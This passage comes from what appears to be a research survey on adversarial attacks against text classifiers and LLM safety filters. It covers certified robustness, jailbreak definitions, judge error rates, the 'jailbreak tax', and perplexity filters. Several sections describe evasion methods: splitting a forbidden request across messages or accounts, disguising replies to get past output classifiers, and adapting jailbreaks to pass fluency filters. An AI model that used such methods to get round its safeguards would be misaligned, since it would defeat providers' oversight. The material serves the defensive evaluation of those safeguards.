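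Participants also suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Unclear meaning made them suspicious, but grammar mistakes did not. They suspected alteration in 73.0% of the altered texts where they saw no grammar errors, but in only 44.6% of those where they did. The automatic checker was again a poor substitute for readers, finding errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants said that the attacks had introduced errors into 40.6%.

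Texts with more altered words seemed more suspicious and kept less of their meaning, though participants labelled them no less accurately. The researchers sampled texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so an attack that usually changes fewer words might do better in practice than in these averages.

### Language models as paraphrasers and judges

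Word-replacement attacks still have the problems that these surveys found. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures. But when people checked a sample of its texts, only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack used a language model to fill in replacement words, and a word can fit its sentence while meaning the opposite of the one it replaces. Nearly all the texts in the sample came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist such edits, which may have required more drastic changes.

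A language model can also reword a whole sentence, and researchers increasingly use one to check the result. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase benchmark questions and to judge whether the paraphrases and other changes, such as typos, were acceptable. The changes kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged. A change had to leave the expected answer the same and remove nothing needed to find it. This test is clear for exam questions because they come with an answer key, but it is harder to apply to messages sent to a safety filter, which don't have one.

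Paraphrases also reduced the models' accuracy less than typos and spacing changes did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 percentage points with paraphrases and 6.49 with spelling and spacing changes, while GPT-5 lost 5.66 and 9.32. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be more robust to paraphrases, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. If the second explanation is right, ordinary paraphrases from a language model are a weak test, and a filter that withstands them might still fail against wording chosen to evade it.

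Other studies accept looser standards. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-written text, three people checked 300 pairs of original and rewritten texts and found that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". A rewrite can stay on topic and still change the meaning. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used a stricter scale for comparing abstracts, from 0 for completely different meanings to 2 for the same meaning. An attack that rewrote abstracts without having to keep their meaning averaged below 1. The study's own attack, which did have to keep the meaning, matched the average score of ordinary paraphrasing.

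If a language model checks the edited texts, the edits may mislead it too. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but only about 61% to 66% of the versions produced by five word-replacement attacks. Either the attacks changed the sentiment of many reviews or they fooled GPT-4o as well as the intended classifier, and people would have to read the reviews to find out which.

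Disagreement between human readers limits how well anyone can check a language model's judgements of whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgements on 150 examples with those of two annotators, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one annotator, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators. The model therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators often disagreed.

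Pinneri and Louizos tested safety filters directly, and their results depend heavily on the quality of the model that judged meaning. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased responses and then discarded the paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one remaining paraphrase flipped a filter's label. For responses that a filter had confidently called safe, this happened less than 1% of the time with all six filters. For responses confidently called unsafe, it happened between 35.7% and 75.0% of the time. An attacker wants this flip from unsafe to safe, though round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that few responses fell into this group.

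Some of these flips may be correct. The researchers checked their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and counted a pair as equivalent if it scored at least 4 out of 5. Only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent by this standard. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised the figure to about 92%, but the judge then found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

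In one published example, the researchers treat "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", and the filter's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. But the first sentence allows authorised people in and the second doesn't, so a filter could reasonably score them differently. The filters' scores also varied within two small sets of paraphrases that the researchers wrote and checked by hand. Filters evidently react to wording, but the measured flip rates probably overstate how often they do so when the meaning is unchanged.

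### Why small steps add up

Even an accurate similarity score gives little protection if the attacker can apply it repeatedly. Suppose each edit must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the *previous* version. An angle with a cosine of 0.9 is about 25.8°. If three edits each turn the embedding by that angle, in the same plane and the same direction, the similarity to the original is

- cos 25.8° ≈ 0.90 after one edit,
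- cos 51.7° ≈ 0.62 after two,
- cos 77.5° ≈ 0.22 after three.

Each step passes the test, but the final text has little measured similarity to the original. This is the worst case for three steps, since edits that turn the embedding in different directions leave it closer to the original. A stricter threshold only slows the drift. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.98, each step can turn the embedding by about 11.5°, so eight steps can take it past a right angle.

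A series of small word substitutions can change a text's meaning. A spammer might change "claim prize" to "claim award", then to "claim grant" and then to "claim subsidy". Each phrase is close in meaning to the one before, but the last could appear in a message from a government office.

The solution is to compare every version with the original. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) changed the rules of an earlier attack for this reason in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The earlier attack looked up replacement words for the current text after each change, and it could replace the same word several times. Jia and colleagues fixed the permitted replacements from the original sentence and allowed each word to change only once. This also made the set of permitted texts much easier to define, because changing one word no longer affected which changes the attacker could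 make to the others.

Measuring edits from the original limits what an attacker can do to one text, but similarity is still not transitive. "Award" may be close enough to "prize", and "grant" close enough to "award", even though "grant" is too far from "prize". A filter that was robust at every text would still have to give the same verdict on every text in a chain of such substitutions.

Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as one word, but such chains would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier of film reviews has to distinguish "good" from "bad", so swapping neighbouring words must change its output for some texts along the chain. The best it can do is be robust on the texts that people actually write.

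### Certificates over fixed synonym lists

Once the permitted replacements are fixed in advance, a defender can try to prove that none of them changes the verdict. Let S(xᵢ) be the list for the i-th word of a text, including the word itself. The feasible set is

F(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(xᵢ) for every i}.

Long texts have too many permitted versions to check each one. Half of the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues studied had at least 10³¹ possible versions. The researchers therefore used interval bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower bounds on the values that permitted replacements could produce at each stage of the classifier.

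The toy spam filter needs only one stage. Suppose the lists allow "collect" to replace "claim" and "award" to replace "prize". In the repaired filter, the first word of "claim prize" then adds between 0 and 2 to the total, and the second adds between 0 and 3. The lowest possible total is 0, which is below the threshold of 4, so the message gets no certificate. If the developer gives "award" a weight of 3 and "collect" a weight of 2, the lowest total becomes 5, and no permitted replacement can get the message past the filter.

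With twenty words and eight alternatives for each, twenty such ranges replace a search through about 10¹⁹ messages.

In a neural network, the ranges pass from layer to layer, and the calculation allows for all values reaching their extremes at once, even if no real text could cause that. The method may therefore fail to certify some robust texts, but any text it certifies is robust. Jia and colleagues also trained their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow.

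Their best classifier of film reviews was certified to stay correct on 74.2% of test reviews under any allowed replacements. An attack that searched for harmful replacements left it correct on 75.0%, so its accuracy under the most harmful allowed replacements lies between the two figures. The same attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier of the same design to 7.9%. On unmodified reviews, the robust classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 81% compared with 89%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

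Later methods changed the proof more than the set of edits allowed to the attacker. *SAFER* (2020) requires the synonym lists to be symmetric, so the attacker can reverse any single replacement. It can also limit how many words the attacker changes. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives closer synonyms a higher probability in its calculation. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still build each list from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, within a maximum distance.

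Chiang and Lee's results suggest that many neighbours in these lists are not synonyms in context, so a classifier trained on them has to ignore some differences that matter. This may account for part of the eight points of accuracy that Jia and colleagues lost. The lists are also incomplete. 24,389 of Jia and colleagues' 50,000 words had no neighbours, so the certificate assumes that an attacker leaves those words unchanged. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't add, delete or reorder words.

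A certificate for "Send me your password", for example, might cover every listed synonym of "send" and "password", but it would not cover "What do you type to log in?", which shares no words with the original message. That question isn't strictly a paraphrase, but a phisher could use it to get the same answer.

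## What must survive when the text is a harmful request

Requiring edits to preserve meaning is too strict for a phisher, who can ask "What do you type to log in?" rather than ask for a password, and for someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chat assistant. A study could instead require that the edited request keep its intent, or only that the attacker get a useful answer. Definitions of a jailbreak usually refer to intent, but the experiments mostly test the answer, using judges that make many mistakes.

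### Meaning, intent and usefulness

Suppose a school's assistant must not do multiplication for pupils. A pupil starts with "Can you work out 12 times 15?" (the answer is 180), then tries four other wordings.

| New request | Says the same thing? | Seeks the same answer? | Reply | Useful to the pupil? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you capable of working out 12 times 15?" | Yes, read literally | No, it asks about ability | "Yes" | No |
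| "How many eggs are in 15 boxes of 12?" | No | Yes | "180" | Yes |
| "Could you calculate 12 times 15?" | Yes | Yes | "170" | No |
| "Write out the 12 times table up to 20" | No | No, it asks for twenty products | A table that includes 180 | Yes |

A meaning-preserving edit keeps what the text says, while an intent-preserving edit keeps the answer that the requester wants. The egg question keeps only the intent, and the question about capability keeps only the literal meaning. The times table gives the pupil the 180 even though the request was for something else.

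Intent in this sense is a property of the request, not the person. If a pupil who is cheating and a teacher who is testing the assistant send the same words, both requests are for the same answer.

Usefulness depends on the model's reply. "Could you calculate 12 times 15?" is a faithful paraphrase, and the model that replied "170" might reply "180" on the next try. Researchers can check meaning or intent by comparing x′ with x before any model replies, so either can limit the feasible set F(x). Usefulness is instead part of the attacker's goal, G(x′), which varies if the model's replies vary between tries.

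### The argument that prompts have no natural limit

The comparison that Rando and colleagues draw between images and prompts amounts to an argument in three steps:

1. A large change to an image can change its correct label, as when a dog replaces a cat, so a study of image classifiers needs a limit that keeps the label the same. Researchers used a small distance from the original as a proxy.
2. A language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input.
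3. No change to the prompt can therefore make such an output correct, so there is no label for a limit to protect.

It follows that any prompt that elicits the output is a successful attack, however little it resembles the starting prompt.

The argument removes only one reason for limiting an attacker's edits. An attacker may still be unable to write in certain fields, or may need to escape an onlooker's notice. Rando and colleagues also call attackers unbounded in prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. But that attacker controls only the planted material, and so can write anything there but is limited in where it can go.

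Step 2 is the most doubtful. If the pupil writes "Please repeat: 12 times 15 is 180", the reply contains the forbidden answer, but Rando and colleagues would not count this as a meaningful attack. The input therefore matters, because whether an output counts depends on how much of it the attacker supplied. This doesn't bring back a limit on distance, because a prompt can contain the answer whether it is close to the original or far from it.

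A better rule would count only what the reply adds. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a judge, JailbreakRadar, that requires a response to add something substantial beyond repeating the prompt. In Mu's set-up, however, judges receive the original question and the response, but not the rewritten prompt. A judge given only "Can you work out 12 times 15?" and "12 times 15 is 180" can't detect that the pupil supplied the number.

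Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could still study artificial limits, such as a prefix of fixed length or a bounded change to a sentence. The certificates for added text are results about such limits. Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether a paper is about real-world security or a well-defined problem studied for scientific understanding.

### Filters that read only the request

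The argument is about what a model writes. An input filter labels what the user writes, so changing that text can change the correct label. The school's filter should flag "Can you work out 12 times 15?" and clear "What is multiplication used for?" If a pupil changes the first question into the second, the filter is right to clear it, as when the cat is replaced with a dog. Step 2 therefore fails for an input filter, and a study of input filters does need a limit on edits that keeps the correct label the same.

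Distance is still the wrong limit. Adding "Never" to "Send me your password" changes the correct label with one word, whereas the egg question shares little with the original except its two numbers and should have the same label. For images, a small enough distance does at least keep the label the same. For text, a limit that keeps the label would be

F(x) = {x′ : x′ seeks the answer that x seeks}.

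The times table example shows that even this may be too narrow. If the school also forbids times tables, the filter should flag a request for one regardless of what the pupil asked first. The provider's policy then determines the correct label, and the feasible set contains every prompt that should be flagged under that policy. The starting request is still convenient for measurement, because an edit that preserves its intent keeps the same label, so nobody has to label the new prompt. Goodfellow defended small changes to images for much the same reason.

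### From a limit on the prompt to a judge of the answer

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a typical formal definition of a successful jailbreak. The attacker may transform a harmful prompt in any way, and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the *original* prompt. The judge never sees the transformed prompt, on the grounds that its wording may have changed too much for anyone to recognise the intent.

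*JailbreakBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, likewise accepts any jailbreak attack and compares them all on the same metrics. In these studies the attacker may use any prompt, and the "same intent" requirement now applies to the answer rather than the prompt.

Judging an attack by the model's reply suits a study of the whole system, because an attacker who gets the forbidden answer has succeeded however they got it. It suits a study of an input filter less well. If a harmful request gets past the filter but the model answers it incorrectly, a strict judge records a failed attack, even though the filter missed a request it should have flagged. If the filter correctly clears a harmless question and the model produces forbidden content anyway, the judge records a success. The resulting success rate combines the filter's mistakes with the model's behaviour.

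*DARWIN* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare the rewritten prompt with the original goal. The prompt passes only if the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints are all intact. A prompt that asks about prevention or for general discussion fails. This check should accept the egg question and reject both the times table and the question about capability. A separate judge scores the response.

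The instructions also require GPT-4o to judge only what the disguised prompt supports, without using the original goal to fill gaps. This precaution is sensible but probably favours mild disguises. If a language model can recover the intent from the prompt alone, a filter of similar ability could too. A prompt may therefore fail the check because it hides its intent well.

When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether it survived rewriting without asking a judge about intent. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems to mention menacing subjects while keeping the numbers and logic the same. Models refused the rewritten problems. GPT-4o then rewrote these menacing versions to be about unicorns and magic potions instead. The researchers kept a menacing version only if the model under attack could solve its harmless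 counterpart, since an error in the first rewrite would probably carry over into the second.

The test seems to have been necessary, because Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. The rewrites may often have lost part of the problem, the odd settings may have confused the model, or the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

### How often judges are wrong

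The earliest automatic judges counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this rule and several other judges with people. Five labellers scored each of 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers took the median. They also ranked the attacks by each judge's scores and by the human scores, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means that they agree and a negative value means that they tend to be reversed.

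| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, a language model with a rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The refusal rule overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to avoid this by computing

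score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but says nothing specific or convincing scores 0. The formula doesn't ask whether the response is *correct*, though. "12 times 15 is 170, because 12 times 10 is 120 and 12 times 5 is 50" is both specific and fairly convincing.

Judges also differ in the kinds of error they make. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several on 100 pairs of prompts and responses that three experts had labelled. One judge missed 74% of the successful jailbreaks, and another wrongly counted 23% of the failures as successes. The study chose Llama Guard, which agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, because it had the lowest false positive rate.

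Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. JADES, which splits the question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. The JADES team also created the first set, so the judge and that set may rest on the same assumptions about what success means, but a different team created the second.

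A judge can have high accuracy and still make many errors in identifying successes. In the second set, which contained no refusals, people labelled 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that called every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5%. Its published scores imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 55 were real. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26% where people found 22%. These rates are close only because the judge also missed 18 successes, which offset much of the effect of the 30 false ones.

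*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results from 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's trained version had classified as harmful. Human labellers judged 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts fit its description of the scores.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, for example, was between 45% and 58% accurate on two of the models' responses to unmodified requests.

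Mu found the same classifier 88.3% accurate on the first of the two sets. The results are compatible because the first set included refusals, which are easy to judge, whereas one judge had already accepted every response in the other study. "Coin flip" therefore describes accuracy on difficult cases. But those cases matter most, because a reported success rate counts only responses that some judge accepted.

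Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

For JADES on the second set, f was 3.9%, the lowest rate Mu measured. At that rate, ten responses would give a 33% chance of a false success, and fifty would give 86%. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted responses that were actually harmful, and this attack's rate became the lowest. The correction is rough, because a request with many accepted responses may have at least one that is a real success, even if most are false.

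The people who labelled responses in that study judged whether the model complied, so they could mark a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to look for actionable help. It also lets one version of the judge search the web before deciding, which may reveal factual errors that a judge would otherwise miss.

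The judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that an output filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly, since it blocks the responses that the judge would have counted as harmful. Harmful responses that both miss are neither blocked nor counted.

### Answers that get worse

A model that complies with a harmful request may still answer it badly. Souly and colleagues reran an attack with a published success rate of 43% and found the full responses mostly vacuous or incoherent. To separate the attacks' effect on answer quality from their effect on refusals, they applied 37 attacks to a model without safety training, which would answer forbidden questions even without an attack. They also applied the attacks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer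 quality the most.

Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in maths and biology, much as the school's assistant refuses multiplication. They define three quantities:

- JailSucc, the share of questions that the attacked model answers at all
- JailUtil, the share of those answers that are correct
- JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil, where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the same model before anyone taught it to refuse

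Suppose a model normally gets 90 of 100 multiplication questions right. Under attack it answers 80 of them, 36 correctly. JailSucc is then 80%, JailUtil is 36/80, or 45%, and the tax is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. A study that counts non-refusals as successes would report 80%, although the attacker got a right answer to only 36% of the questions.

The tax varied widely among eight attacks, even among those with similar success rates. The largest drop in maths accuracy was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, so a tax of 91% left it answering about 8% correctly. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, so learning to refuse had not destroyed the underlying ability. The biology questions had four options each, so if Llama 3.1 70B lost all its knowledge, it would still score 25% by random guessing, a tax of about 68%.

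In these tests, larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that among newer models, the larger ones did lose less. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Losses were greater on tasks that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least.

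Differences between the attacks may explain much of the disagreement. The heaviest losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt and may change the question. Nikolić and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by telling that model to leave the question alone. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, sometimes in code, which kept all its information. A more capable model can decode a question better, but it can't recover a number that a rewrite has removed. The "tax" can therefore include lost intent as well as lost ability, and only lost ability should shrink as models improve.

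Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This seems right for the strongest models and attacks they tested, but long tasks may be different. In a preliminary experiment, a subset of the attacks caused an average loss of 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful had to carry out a task over many steps.

### When a filter also reads the answer

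An input filter may miss the egg question, and an output filter that reads only "180" can't know that the number is a product. A filter that reads the question and the reply together has a better chance. To get past filters at both ends, the attacker needs

s_in(x′) < t_in, s_out(x′, r) < t_out, and a reply r that is still useful,

where s_in and s_out are the filters' scores and t_in and t_out are the thresholds at which they flag. The added condition concerns the reply, which the attacker can influence only through the model. Rewording the question is no longer enough if the reply states the forbidden answer plainly. The model would have to disguise the reply in a way that the attacker can undo, and the extra work may introduce mistakes.

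Of the 28 attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 disguised both the question and the reply. The researchers applied each attack to 25 prompts that broke Anthropic's rules on biology, and had the company's deployed classifier score the whole exchange. Most attacks almost never got past it. Some complex codes got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

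The researchers measured evasion on the 25 prompts and accuracy on the science questions, so these figures don't show how often a single attempt both got past the classifier and produced a correct answer. The researchers also counted an exchange as evasion whenever the classifier didn't block it, so the count may include exchanges in which the model refused or gave an empty answer.

### Requests spread over several messages

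So far, x has been a single message. Suppose the pupil instead asks "What is 15 + 15 + 15 + 15?" and then "What is 60 + 60 + 60?" The assistant is allowed to do addition, so it replies "60" and "180". The pupil now has the answer to 12 times 15, although neither message asks for a multiplication.

A filter that checks one message at a time is right to clear both. By the definition of robustness for single messages, it has made no mistake at all. The failure appears only if x is the whole conversation, which can deserve a flag even when every message in it deserves to pass:

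s(m₁) < t and s(m₂) < t, but s(m₁, m₂) ≥ t.

When an attacker splits one harmful question into two messages, the conversation can keep the original intent even though neither message expresses it alone. A study of such requests therefore has to specify both which edits the attacker may make and what counts as one input.

The same choice affects the judge. If it scores each reply separately against "Can you work out 12 times 15?", the reply "60" fails and the reply "180" passes. If the pupil had asked for three products to add up later, every reply might fail even though the pupil got everything needed. *ADVERSA* (2026) had three judges score 15 conversations round by round, for up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. Scoring by round works for these cases, where one reply gives the answer away, but they don't show whether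 it works when someone divides a request into harmless parts.

If a harmful request is divided so that each part of the answer is acceptable, there may be no forbidden output to prevent. Rando and colleagues mention such requests in reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easy to prevent because certain outputs are always wrong.

A filter that checks the whole conversation but has only the text can't distinguish evasion from innocent use. A pupil who is really adding up four bus fares of 15 and then three bills of 60 sends exactly the same messages as a pupil evading the filter. The filter must treat the two conversations alike, just as the spam filter had to treat the honest message about the staff award like the padded spam. Evasion can also extend beyond one conversation. The evading pupil can ask the second question in a new chat or from a friend's account, and the provider may be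 unable to connect the two. Or the pupil can ask only for 15 + 15 + 15 + 15 and add the three sixties on paper, so 180 never appears in any text the filter could check.

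## Fluency as a limit on prompts

An edited request can keep its intent and still look very odd, for example if a string of unrelated word fragments follows it. Many studies of text attacks exclude such edits by requiring the altered text to be inconspicuous or fluent. Whether a real attacker must meet this requirement depends on who or what reads the text. On a chat service, an automatic detector usually reads it, and fluency then means low perplexity.

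### Whether an attack must be inconspicuous

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that requiring imperceptible edits has little point in security tasks. For example, someone trying to get an offensive message past a website's filter needs it to pass and still offend readers, which it does even if they notice the altered spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore rank an attacker's aims, putting fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and well-written text.

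One study compared five published attacks with a crude one of its own, which changes characters inside words and adds text at the start or end. People rated how well altered toxic comments kept their malicious meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. The crude attack scored 1.98 and the published ones between 0.35 and 1.45. But on two collections of spam, where the attacks had access only to the filter's verdicts, none of them, including the crude one, succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

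Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) emphasize this point in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. A fake review has to convince shoppers after it gets past the website's filter, and a phishing email has to convince people trained to look for clumsy writing. These readers judge the text by itself, as in the non-suspicion constraint of Morris and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues add that suspicion comes in degrees. One misspelling in a film review may pass for a typing error, while several strange word choices suggest that a computer was involved.

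The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both derive the limit from what the attacker wants a reader to do. A chat user usually has no human reader to convince, but a provider can require fluent prompts by running a detector. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, note that perplexity filters are an established defence and that NVIDIA recommends using one in production.

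### Perplexity in a two-word model

Any language model can supply a perplexity. The simplest useful one is a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it. To build one, a developer counts pairs of neighbouring words in a large body of text and computes

P(w | v) = (times w follows v) / (times any word follows v).

A pair that never occurred would get a probability of zero, so the developer first adds 1 to the count of every possible pair. Suppose a tiny corpus gives these counts, with the extra 1s included:

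| Pair | Count | All pairs with the same first word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim your | 25 | 100 | 1/4 |
| your prize | 100 | 900 | 1/9 |
| claim prize | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| prize your | 1 | 400 | 1/400 |

The perplexity of a text with W words is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of its W − 1 pairs:

PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_W₋₁)]^(1/(W−1)).

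"Claim your prize" has two pairs, so its perplexity is √(4 × 9) = 6. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely words. "Claim prize your" contains the same words in an order that never appears in the corpus, and its perplexity is √(100 × 400) = 200. A filter that rejects anything above 50 would reject the scrambled message and pass the fluent one.

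### The threat model

Boreiko and colleagues built a bigram model from a trillion tokens of text, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. Their filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside. The prompt passes only if every window scores below 38,276. The feasible set is therefore

F = {x′ : every eight-token window of x′ has a perplexity below 38,276}.

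This definition does not include the starting prompt x, so the limit does not require measuring the distance between prompts. It resembles the non-suspicious action space of Gilmer and colleagues, but uses a detector instead of a person. The attacker must separately preserve the request's intent, which a judge checks using the model's answer. The attacker sends one message and can't change the system prompt, the template or the start of the reply.

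The researchers set the filter's threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text would pass. At that threshold, the filter rejected all 95 unreadable suffixes from an earlier attack and passed 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary instructions, which averaged about 30 tokens. Models based on counts of longer sequences were worse at separating ordinary text from unreadable suffixes, because ordinary writing contains many longer sequences that don't appear even in a huge corpus.

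This test is lenient because a window fails only when several of its pairs are very unlikely. If six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100, the seventh would need a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰ to push the window over the threshold, and no pair can be that rare in a corpus of a trillion tokens.

The sliding window also prevents an attacker from diluting gibberish with ordinary prose. Adding fluent sentences would lower an average over the whole prompt, but appending text can't lower the highest window score, so the filter is monotone in this respect. However, the score measures how unusual the text is, not whether it is harmful.

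### Counts instead of a neural network

Earlier perplexity filters used a neural language model, often the one the filter protects. Boreiko and colleagues prefer counts for three reasons. Neural models assign different perplexities to the same text, so a limit based on the target model would change from one target to the next, and success rates on different models would again be measured over different feasible sets. A neural network may also have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Finally, looking up counts is fast and needs no graphics processor.

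Counts are also easier to inspect, because anyone can see which pairs raised a window's score and which part of the corpus they came from. Using them, the researchers found that successful attacks on Llama 2 7B relied heavily on unseen pairs when there was no filter, but used common pairs when they had to pass one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairs were fairly ordinary even without a filter. The researchers suggest that its developers had trained it to resist gibberish.

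Their other reason concerns the computation needed to test a defence. They adapted the strongest attack to each kind of filter and ran it on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. Its success rate fell from 0.90 without a filter to 0.62 with either the bigram filter or a neural filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity. But attacking the neural filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as attacking the bigram filter, so researchers who stopped too early would have concluded that the neural filter was safer.

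### Computation as a second budget

The threat model therefore includes how much computation an attack needs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The number of FLOPs doesn't depend on the machine. Like an attacker's knowledge, a computation budget affects whether the attacker finds a winning prompt but not whether one exists.

The median attack took 5.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against the bigram filter and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ against the neural one. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is roughly 9 minutes and 39 minutes. Boreiko and colleagues say the extra computation creates a false sense of robustness, and they are right about an attacker who can spare half an hour. A provider might still value the delay if attackers had to repeat the work for thousands of requests.

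Chen and colleagues instead count how many times an attack queries the filter. On one spam collection, a published attack averaged 4,336 queries per message, while their own crude attack averaged 60. The two budgets restrict different attackers, because a provider can see and limit queries but can't see how much computation someone uses on their own copy of a model.

### Success rates with and without the limit

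Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They ran each attack in its original form without the filter, then adapted it to submit only text the filter would accept. The table gives the average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | Part of the prompt it may change | No fluency limit | With the limit |
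|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Text after the request, inside a fixed template | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Text after the request | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Text before the request | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | The wording of the whole request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Text after the request, of any length | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter stopped nearly all the PRS and GCG prompts when the attacks were not designed to evade it, reducing the success of PRS from 0.89 to almost nothing. When PRS was adapted to the filter, its success could still reach 0.82. Testing only the original attacks would have overstated the filter's protection, so an evaluation also needs adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

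The reduction varied among models. The success rate of PRS fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on Llama 2 7B, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B. A few rates for the weaker attacks rose slightly under the limit. For example, BEAST's rose from 0.03 to 0.05 on Llama 2 7B. The limit only shrinks the feasible set, so it can't make more requests vulnerable. These increases are therefore small cases of hardness inversion and probably reflect chance in the searches.

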